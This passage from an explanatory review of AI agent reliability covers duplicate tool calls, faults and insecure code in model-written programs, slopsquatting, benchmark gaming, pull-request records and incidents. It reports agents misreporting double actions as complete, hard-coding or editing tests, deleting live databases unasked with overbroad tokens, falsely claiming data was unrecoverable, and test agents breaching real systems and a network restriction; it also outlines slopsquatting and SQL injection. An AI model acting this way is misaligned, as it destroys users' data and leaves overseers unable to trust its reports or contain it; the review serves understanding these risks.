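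A harness can also check whether a call took effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a harness that waits after an unclear reply, looks for the expected change and repeats the call only if the change is missing. If the service accepts one, the harness also adds a key that lets the service ignore repeated calls. In simulated tests with one small Gemini model and two tasks, this reduced duplicate actions. The harness calculates the key from the agent, the action, its arguments and a time window, so two identical, intended refunds in the same window could get the same key, and the service would ignore the second.

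In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) proves that an agent cannot always prevent duplicates just by checking whether a request took effect before resending it. If the original request never arrived, the agent must eventually resend it to finish the task. If the original is merely delayed until after the resend, the agent sees the same evidence, resends the request and causes a duplicate. Waiting before checking solves the problem only if the service has a known maximum delay.

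Li then ran 25,930 simulated tasks involving actions such as payments, emails and posts. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caused duplicates in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. When the original request was still in progress, they caused duplicates in 56% of runs, with rates from 25% for Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered a request twice, the rate was 74%, and the agent received no error.

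Four models also ran with keys available for every action that could otherwise create a duplicate. They used the keys in 98% of runs with a fault, without being told to. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for delayed requests and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice. The remaining duplicates occurred when the model left the key off its original request or changed it for the retry. A harness could prevent both errors by creating one key for each intended action and attaching it to every attempt.

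Other remedies were less effective. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking prevented duplicates in 84% of runs, compared with 92% when using keys without the wait. When the harness retried actions automatically without showing the model, the share of tasks completed without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%, because the harness repeated actions before the model could check them.

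Even the low rates of duplicate actions after lost replies depended partly on the prompt, which ended every task with a request to perform each action exactly once. Without that request, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% across six models in cases where a check could have prevented the duplicate, mostly because of the weaker models.

Agents also rarely reported the duplicates they caused. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these runs, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. A shop that relied on these reports would learn of a double refund only from its payment records or from the customer.

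## How model-written programs go wrong

An agent can fail even when every tool works if the program it wrote is wrong. Some faulty programs stop with an error message, which signals that something needs fixing. Others finish normally but return a wrong total, expose customer data or delete a file that nobody mentioned.

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied faults that produce an error. They collected 86,726 faulty programs that seven models had written for programming-contest problems in C++, Java, C and Rust. Before a program in these languages can run, a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine and rejects it if it breaks the rules of the language. The compiler rejected 52,669 of the programs, and the other 34,057 crashed while running. A language model classified the causes. On 600 programs that people had also labelled, its labels matched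 theirs exactly 81% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the type of failure. The sample included only programs that failed, so the study shows which errors are common among failures but not how often model-written programs fail.

### Programs that do not start or that crash

The most common compile error in C++ and C was a missing import, the line that makes a library's functions available to the program, at 57% of compile errors in C++ and 36% in C. In Java and Rust, the most common was a mismatch between data types, at 43% in each. For example, one Java program tried to divide an object that Java uses for very large numbers by an ordinary number.

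Nogueira and colleagues counted far more basic mistakes in some models' programs than in others', although they conclude that all models make them often. On the same C++ problems, Qwen2.5 14B made 2,486 compile errors, including 1,331 missing imports. GPT-oss-120b, the most recent model in the study, made 102, only one of which was a missing import. None of the seven models tested was among the leading models of 2026, which probably make even fewer of these mistakes.

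Most code actions are in Python, which detects these faults at different times. Python checks a program's grammar before running any of it, so the newline error that spoiled some models' scripts in Patel and colleagues' experiment did no damage beyond the failed attempt. But a missing import causes an error only when the program reaches the line that needs it. A program that refunds 40 customers and then tries to save a report with a library it never imported will crash after issuing the refunds. If the agent fixes the import and reruns the whole program, it may refund the customers twice.

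The most common cause of crashes was reading or writing outside the bounds of a list or another block of memory. These errors made up 60% of crashes in C++, 51% in C, 46% in Java and 28% in Rust. Their share of crashes also rose with problem difficulty, from 36% at the easiest level to 48% at the hardest.

### Programs that run and give a wrong answer

The same mistake can crash a program in one language and give a wrong answer in another. Suppose a shop wants to know how its sales changed from month to month between January and April, and a model writes this Python program:

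```python
sales = [120, 130, 125, 140]

for i in range(len(sales)):
    print(sales[i] - sales[i - 1])
```

The program prints −20, 10, −5 and 15. The last three numbers are right, but the first should not be there, because the data contains no month before January. The program looks up January's predecessor at position −1, which in Python means the last item in the list, so it subtracts April's sales from January's. The result looks like an ordinary bad month. In Java, position −1 does not exist, so the same mistake would stop the program with an error, as happened with one of the Java programs in Nogueira and colleagues' sample.

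Arithmetic can also go wrong silently. Computers often store whole numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a result that is too large overflows. With Java's ordinary whole numbers, 70,000 × 70,000 gives 605,032,704 instead of 4,900,000,000, and the program keeps running. In debug mode, Rust stops the program when a number overflows. Overflow caused 44% of the Rust crashes in the study but only 4% to 5% of those in the other three languages. The researchers suggest that model-written code in those three languages may often contain overflows that nobody notices.

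A language with few recorded crashes of some kind may just be worse at detecting the errors that cause them. Misreading input accounted for 26% of crashes in Java and 22% in Rust, but only 4% in C++ and 1% in C. Common input functions in C and C++ skip unexpected spaces and empty lines, so the program may continue with the wrong values instead of crashing.

Nogueira and colleagues left out programs that ran but gave wrong answers, because classifying them requires a judgement about what the program was supposed to do. Other research suggests that such programs are common. Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026), in *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, tested agents on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They analysed the failures of four models and found that, depending on the model, the agent had finished normally but delivered wrong code in 50% to 96% of failed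 runs. In most of the other failed runs, the agent itself crashed.

### Programs that work but are insecure

A program can give the right answer to every ordinary request and still let an attacker in. Suppose a model writes this function to look up a customer in a database:

```python
def find_customer(db, name):
    query = f"SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '{name}'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
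```

For the name `Smith`, it returns customers called Smith. But the function pastes whatever the user types into the database command. If someone types `' OR '1'='1`, the command becomes a request for every customer whose name is empty or for whom 1 equals 1, and the function returns the whole table. This attack is called SQL injection. The usual repair is to send the name separately, so that the database treats it only as data:

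```python
    query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found security weaknesses in about 40% of the programs that an early version of GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks. Later benchmarks test separately whether a program works and whether it is secure. For BaxBench, published in 2025, Vero and colleagues asked models to build the server side of small web applications, then tested whether each program worked and tried to break into it. The best model, OpenAI's o1, produced working code for 62% of the 392 tasks. On average across the models, the researchers could exploit about half of the working programs.

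SusVibes, also from 2025, tests agents on 200 requests for new features in existing open-source projects. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 61% of the requests, but only 10.5% of its solutions were also secure. The benchmark is deliberately limited to features that human programmers had first built with a security flaw, so its tasks are riskier than ordinary ones. Developers have since replaced the models behind both results. The results show that the share of code that works can be much higher than the share that is safe to use, but they are poor estimates of how secure a current model's code is.

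### Programs that do more than was asked

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the spreadsheets in a folder called `exports` that are more than 30 days old, but to leave its subfolders alone. With a helper function that calculates a file's age, the agent might write:

```python
for path in Path("exports").rglob("*.csv"):
    if age_in_days(path) > 30:
        path.unlink()
```

The program deletes every file it should, but `rglob` also searches subfolders, so if the shop keeps its old accounts in `exports/archive`, the program deletes those too. The correct function, `glob`, differs by one letter. In a test folder without subfolders, a program using either function deletes the same files.

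Tests usually check that an agent made the requested change, but much less often check for other changes. Thinkingbox is an exception, because it compares the whole database with the expected result and fails an agent that makes an extra change. This check is harder for an agent with a shell, which could change files anywhere on the machine. Agents in real use have also deleted data without being asked to.

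### Packages that do not exist

Code that a program installs can also make it do something its user never asked for. Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of code published by other people. Python programmers usually get them from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. A single command downloads and installs a package, and the package's code can run during installation.

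Models sometimes write code that names a nonexistent package, which researchers call package hallucination. Normally the installation fails. However, anyone with an email address can publish a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. An attacker can therefore ask popular models many coding questions, collect the package names they invent and publish malicious code under those names. When a model later suggests one of these names to someone else, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on that person's machine. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. An agent with a shell may run the installation command itself, before anyone has looked at the name.

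In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes an early demonstration by the researcher Bar Lanyado. Lanyado noticed that models repeatedly generated instructions to install `huggingface-cli`, a package that did not exist. He published a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Automated systems also download new packages, so probably fewer than 30,000 people installed it because of a model's output.

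*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2024; USENIX Security Symposium 2025) is the main study of how often models invent packages. The researchers used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Half of the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

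Slopsquatting works only if models repeat the same invented names. To test whether they do, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each of them ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker who runs a prompt several times can therefore pick out the names most likely to reach other users.

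Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment with the same prompts and five newer models. The share of package names that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, invented 4.8%, so the large gap between commercial and open models had disappeared, at least among the strongest open models. Small open models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39% of its package names, and a version with 6.7 billion invented 13% in Python but 45% in Rust.

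The 2024 and 2026 rates are only roughly comparable, because the two studies identified packages differently. Spracklen and colleagues mainly asked each model which packages its code needed. Churilov took the names from installation commands and import statements in the code. In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the name of the package, and earlier versions of his paper counted some correct imports as invented packages. Correcting this and other errors lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

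Churilov also checked whether anyone had registered the invented names, and found that 25 of 2,282 (about 1%) were in use after about six months. At least one had contained malware, which npm removed. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware. 104 invented names were common to all five models, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of every model in the study.

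A harness can look up each package in the registry before installing it, but this catches only names that nobody has registered. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the invented names from small local models already existed on PyPI as lookalikes or low-quality packages. A list of approved packages would block these too, along with legitimate packages that nobody has approved yet. Neither study tested agents that can search a registry or read documentation before choosing a package. Such agents may invent fewer names.

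### Why passing tests is weak evidence

Developers often judge a model's program by running tests, which give it chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests miss any fault that those inputs do not trigger. The sales program above would pass a test that checked only the changes for February to April, and the insecure database function would pass any test that used only ordinary names.

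Many test collections cover too little. The problems in Nogueira and colleagues' study come from *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark based on an existing collection of contest problems, most of which came with a single test. *PROBE* added more tests, some of them written by a language model, bringing the average to about 20 per problem. To check the tests, its creators made small deliberate changes to correct programs, and the tests detected about 89% of the changes. Some of the undetected changes may not have affected the results, but others were probably real faults. The creators also did not systematically test extreme cases, partly because some of the inputs would have been too long for a model to write.

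A model can also write code to satisfy the tests instead of solving the problem. Suppose a shop's tests check that a 2 kg parcel costs $5.90 to ship and a 10 kg parcel costs $12.50. This function passes both:

```python
def shipping_cost(weight_kg):
    if weight_kg == 2:
        return 5.90
    return 12.50
```

The program charges $12.50 for every parcel that does not weigh exactly 2 kg. An agent that can edit files can also cheat by changing the tests or finding the expected answers on the machine.

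Cheating can greatly distort a measurement. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider either figure robust. To tell which is closer to the truth, someone has to examine how the model got each answer as well as the program's output.

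Tests can also reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from Python projects, and it grades an agent's solutions by running tests on the changed code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might, for example, require the exact wording of an error message that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original solution can pass such a test, while one that solves the problem independently may fail, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better programming.

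Code that passes fair tests may still not be good enough to use. In another 2026 study, METR asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Their reasons included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their patches after the review, which human contributors normally do.

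### Finding and repairing faults

An agent can run a program it has written, read the errors or test results and try again, which researchers call self-repair. But it can only respond to faults that something has revealed. The table shows how four of the faults described above might be detected. Static analysis software looks for known kinds of mistake in a program without running it.

| Fault | Error message | Tests | Static analysis |
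|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | Yes, once Python reaches the line | If a test runs that line | Yes |
| January compared with April | None | If a test checks the first result | Unlikely |
| Database command built from user input | Only for names with an apostrophe, such as O'Brien | If a test tries such a name | Yes, with a security checker |
| Deletion in subfolders | None | If the test folder has subfolders | Unlikely |

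Removing an error does not always make the program correct. Nogueira and colleagues gave models the error message and up to two more attempts after a failure. The models removed about 80% of missing-import errors, but only 12% of all missing-import errors ended with a program that passed every test. Another 68% ended with a program that compiled but had another fault. Crashes were harder to repair. Depending on the type of crash, roughly 60% to 75% of the revised programs still crashed or no longer compiled, and no more than 10% passed every test.

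These low rates come mostly from small or older models. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, tested four models, two of which reason at length before answering. The models solved 72% to 89% of 450 programming problems in Python on their first attempt. The researchers then took the 32 problems that the models failed most often and allowed up to ten attempts at each. After every failure, the harness sent back the error message or a failed test with the expected output. The reasoning models kept improving over several attempts and gained much more than the others. All the models found syntax errors and crashes easier to fix than logic errors.

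In a preliminary run on a subset of the problems, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved between 63% and 69% within ten attempts, depending on the randomness setting. Some of this success may be luck, since the model had ten chances at each problem. In another preliminary run, the success rate stopped rising after the eighth attempt. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier research on self-repair found modest gains, limited by how well a model could explain its own mistakes.

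A model that is sent a failed test's input and expected answer can add a special case for that input, as in the shipping function. Keeping some tests hidden makes this easier to detect. Zhang and Kothari's harness checked each attempt against the programming website's full set of tests, so a special case for one test would rarely have been enough to pass.

Static analysis can find faults that no test triggers, but it cannot show whether a program does what its user wanted. In Yubeaton and colleagues' chip-design experiment, giving agents two extra tools for checking the structure of their code changed the success rates of four models by between −1.1 and +2.2 percentage points. The agents already had a compiler and a simulator, which may have left little for the new tools to find. Scores rose more, by 3 to 5 points for three of the four models, when the prompt instructed agents to read all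 the files, plan their changes and compile the result before finishing.

Running the design in a simulator was more closely linked to success. With the improved prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the simulator in 64% of its successful runs and 41% of its failed ones. Simulation may not have caused the success, because easier problems may also be easier to simulate. With the original prompt, GLM-4.7 used the simulator in 97% of its runs and Gemini in 18%, yet Gemini solved more problems. The researchers suspect GLM-4.7 kept running the tools without making good use of the results.

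A second model can review the code for any kind of fault, including differences between the program and the request. For simple questions, even the model that wrote the code can be a useful reviewer. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether the packages each had named were real, and three answered correctly more than 75% of the time. A registry lookup would identify unregistered names more accurately, but a model might also recognise that a registered name is suspicious. A model can also review its own program as a whole, as in the checklist method of LeVine and colleagues.

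Review works better for some types of bug than for others. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026) tested two small models on finding 349 known bugs in Python code. They were correct about 60% of the time when the bug was a missing check for an empty value, but only 17% to 22% of the time when it involved several parts of a program. Leading models are much stronger, so these figures are a poor guide to how many bugs they would find.

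Stronger reviewing models may still miss bugs that people find. A separate study, also called *PROBE* (2026), sorted bugs reported by leading coding agents and bugs fixed by maintainers into 33 types. The agents reported relatively more local faults, such as a wrong comparison or an unhandled empty value. The maintainers fixed relatively more bugs where a program handled only some of its possible inputs, or where the functions it offered to other programs behaved incorrectly. The agents' reports resembled one another much more closely than they resembled the maintainers' fixes, so adding a third or fourth model as a reviewer may not catch the bugs that the others miss. But maintainers mostly learn about bugs that users run into, and some of the agents' findings may be real faults that nobody has encountered yet.

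## What usage records and incident reports show

Usage records and incident reports provide evidence from real use. Benchmarks, by contrast, consist of tasks that researchers chose, and a failed attempt usually harms nobody. Usage records include successes as well as failures, so researchers can use them to calculate failure rates. Incident reports describe single cases in which something went wrong, often in much more detail.

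### Pull requests written by agents

The largest public record of agents at work consists of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The project's developers can discuss a pull request, ask for revisions, and then merge it into the code or close it.

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collected 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on the code-sharing site GitHub by 1 August 2025. The agents were OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests because it includes reviews and comments. This subset covers 2,807 projects, each starred by more than 100 users. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) uses a later version of AIDev, which has 2.7 million pull requests and runs to November 2025.

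The acceptance rate for agents' pull requests depends heavily on which ones a study counts. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), which uses the AIDev dataset, reports an average acceptance rate of 83% for Codex and 45% for Copilot. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) uses the same dataset but puts Copilot at 68.0%. It left out pull requests that were still open and kept only those that someone other than their creator had reviewed or commented on. The filter removed about four-fifths of the sample.

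Acceptance rates vary with the sample of pull requests and the type of work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 6,774 merged and 4,274 rejected pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars, an acceptance rate of 61%. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had rejected 46% of 3,225 bug fixes by the four agents other than Codex. Projects accepted 92% of Codex's changes to documentation, and all the agents had higher acceptance rates for documentation and other maintenance than for changes to what a program does. An agent that gets more documentation and maintenance work will therefore have a higher overall rate.

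Part of the gap between Codex and Copilot may come from work that never reached a pull request. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), Copilot and Devin open pull requests through their own accounts, while the other three agents, including Codex, use the account of the developer who launched them. A developer who dislikes Codex's code may discard it rather than propose it under their own name. AIDev would not include that run, because it records pull requests, not agent sessions.

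*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejected pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Maintainers may also reject a change because the project no longer needs it or somebody else has already made it.

A pull request can be merged without anyone checking it. In AIDev's smaller collection, only 39.7% of agents' pull requests received a review or comment from an account other than their author's, and 24.2% received a formal review. In many merges, a developer may simply have accepted the work of an agent they had launched themselves.

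Review is more common in organisations with established procedures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. This suggests that the gap came from a few people who opened many pull requests with AI, not from a general habit of accepting AI-written code without review. The study counts code with no visible trace of AI as human-written, so the comparison may be imprecise.

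### How long merged code lasts

Researchers have also measured how long a line of code stays in a project before someone modifies it, with conflicting results. One study found that human-written lines lasted longer than those of every agent it covered. Another found no significant difference overall, but more bug fixes to agents' code.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how far the choice of method explains such conflicts. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests, some by agents and some by people, in 215 projects. They ran 88 analyses that differed in reasonable ways, such as whether they gave equal weight to each line or to each pull request, and whether they counted renaming a variable as a modification.

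Code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and almost no choice of method reversed this. The result for Devin, which works more independently, depended on the statistical method. When the analysis treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that people or agents modified Devin's code sooner than human code. But a single edit can rewrite thousands of lines in one project, and when the analysis allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 showed a difference, no more than chance would produce.

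The survival of a line of code is also an uncertain sign of its quality. The line may last because it is correct, because nobody uses that part of the program, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Researchers can use a company's internal records to compare the same developers before and after they start using agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers mainly used Cursor and Claude Code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

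The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

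The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
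| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but they report in a footnote that it fell from 91% to 85%, which means the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Some of the later pull requests may still have been open when the data ended. After adjusting for size, AI-labelled pull requests were about as likely to be merged as others by the same developer in the same month.

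Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, but their number rose. He et al. estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers made, on average, 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

The records also don't show whether the reverted code came from an AI tool. AI-labelled pull requests were about 6 percentage points less likely to be reverts, but a revert is the pull request that undoes an earlier change. The difference may only mean that people usually undo changes without an AI tool's help.

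In another check, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository (the store of a project's code) in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-labelled pull request. This test is rough because it lacks data on which files changed. He and colleagues read the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, not as proof that quality held up, because these measures can miss defects that surface months later. The AI-labelled pull requests may also have been safer changes to begin with.

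The company was an unusually favourable place for the experiment, with no limits on tool spending and many new projects. The estimated increase was much smaller in repositories created before 2022, at 12%, and was not statistically significant.

Stack Overflow's 2026 survey suggests that developers' trust in AI depends on whether they can check its work. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that almost half of respondents trust AI when they can easily verify its output, but only 6.6% would trust it with important decisions. The 30,903 valid responses came from volunteers whom Stack Overflow recruited partly through its own site and mailing list, so they may not represent developers in general. These questions also measured attitudes, not how often developers check AI output. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer almost halved,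 so developers may value checking but not have time for it.

### How long agents run and when people step in

Pull requests show what an agent delivered, but not how closely anyone supervised it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions in Claude Code and a separate sample of tool calls from customers who build their own agents on the company's API. Claude labelled the data because privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the records directly.

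In this study, a turn is everything the agent does between starting work and stopping, which may include many tool calls. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Turn length did not jump when Anthropic released new models, so the rise probably also reflects users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and changes to the harness.

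Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

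The groups may also contain different kinds of people. This part of the study covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025 and appeared in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing from the beginning to let an agent run.

Users interrupted the agent for several reasons, so the number of interruptions is not a count of errors. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The study does not establish whether it asked at the right moments.

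The API sample contained 998,481 tool calls, nearly half of them for software engineering. Claude's labels suggest that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that a person was involved in some way in 73%. The share with human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic checked the labels and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of calls involving a person are probably lower.

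Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Anthropic could not link calls into whole sessions or reliably distinguish real actions from tests, and agents that make many calls count for more in the results. The labels also depend on each call's context. If an agent deletes a live database but its context describes the data as a test copy, the call may look harmless in the records.

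### PocketOS: one request deletes a live database

A well-documented incident can show that a particular failure is possible, but not how often it happens, because nobody has counted the sessions in which an agent had the same opportunity and did no harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469 but has no such count either. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so even a very rare failure would produce some incidents.

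On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The database held the live data of PocketOS's customers. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

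According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files on Railway. According to both accounts, nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent then needed permission to delete the volume. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for a program, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account.

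The agent used this token to send a single deletion request to Railway's API, which carried it out immediately without requiring confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API had no such grace period.

The volume held the production database. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared from view along with the data. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

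Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered PocketOS's data, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has everything back. Reports that the data was lost for good rely on Crane's first post, which he wrote when Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, but he does not say which copy Railway used.

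The two accounts still differ on whether a token's access could be limited. Crane writes that every Railway token gives complete access. Abdelwahab says that customers could also create tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, though he admits that the setup process did not make this choice clear. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. But these limits do not appear to restrict which actions a token allows, so Crane could not have created one that could only be used to change domains.

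Some of the danger existed even without an AI agent. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. After the PocketOS incident, the company extended the 48-hour delay to the API and began delaying the deletion of backups, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026).

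Crane says the agent's instructions included rules against destructive commands. The rule he quotes is mainly about git, a system for tracking versions of code, and an instruction in a prompt cannot block a request anyway. He does not say in his post whether Cursor was set to ask for approval before running commands, so it is unclear whether a person had the chance to stop this command.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had violated its rules. The model generated this explanation, which Crane calls a confession, from a conversation that contained the rules, the command and a request to explain what had gone wrong, so it does not establish why the agent deleted the volume. Someone with the session log could check parts of the explanation, such as whether the agent had read Railway's documentation,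 but could not confirm the stated motive. The model might give a different motive if asked again.

### Other deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his production database, which held records of more than a thousand executives and companies. He said he had repeatedly told it to make no further changes, but it could still run commands on live data. The agent then wrote that he could not restore the data, but the restore function worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically. Lemkin's own posts are the main source for his instructions and the agent's messages.

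In December 2025 a user of Claude Code reported that it had deleted the home directory on his Mac, the folder that holds a person's documents, settings and other files. According to his post, which is not an independent finding, the agent meant to clear out some project folders, but its command also included `~/`, shorthand for the home directory. If the command ran with the user's own permissions, as shell commands normally do, the operating system would generally have allowed the deletion.

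In September 2026 an agent on a Windows computer allegedly deleted about 48,000 files through junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder elsewhere on the machine. A program that follows junctions while deleting a folder's contents also deletes files outside that folder. A person who approved the command after reading only the folder's name would have had no warning of this.

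### Tests that reached real systems

In several cases in 2026, agents under test reached real systems outside test environments that developers had assumed were isolated. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. OpenAI said in September that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI also paused most work in which its most capable models use tools,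 after an agent in training got past a network restriction on 20 September. The July cases arose in tests of the ability to attack computer systems, so they are stronger evidence about failed isolation than about what agents do in ordinary work.

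## Attacks through tool results and unsafe execution in agent software

PocketOS lost its database without an attacker, but an attacker can cause the same kind of damage through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in text that an agent will read. The agent can follow the attacker's instructions even when the user's request is harmless and every tool works correctly.

### Why model output is untrusted

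Programmers normally treat text from strangers as untrusted because it can turn into part of a command, as the customer's name could in the earlier database example. A language model's output needs the same caution, even if the user is honest, because it depends on everything in the context window. That includes web pages, emails and files that other people wrote, and anyone who can put text in the window can influence what the model writes next.

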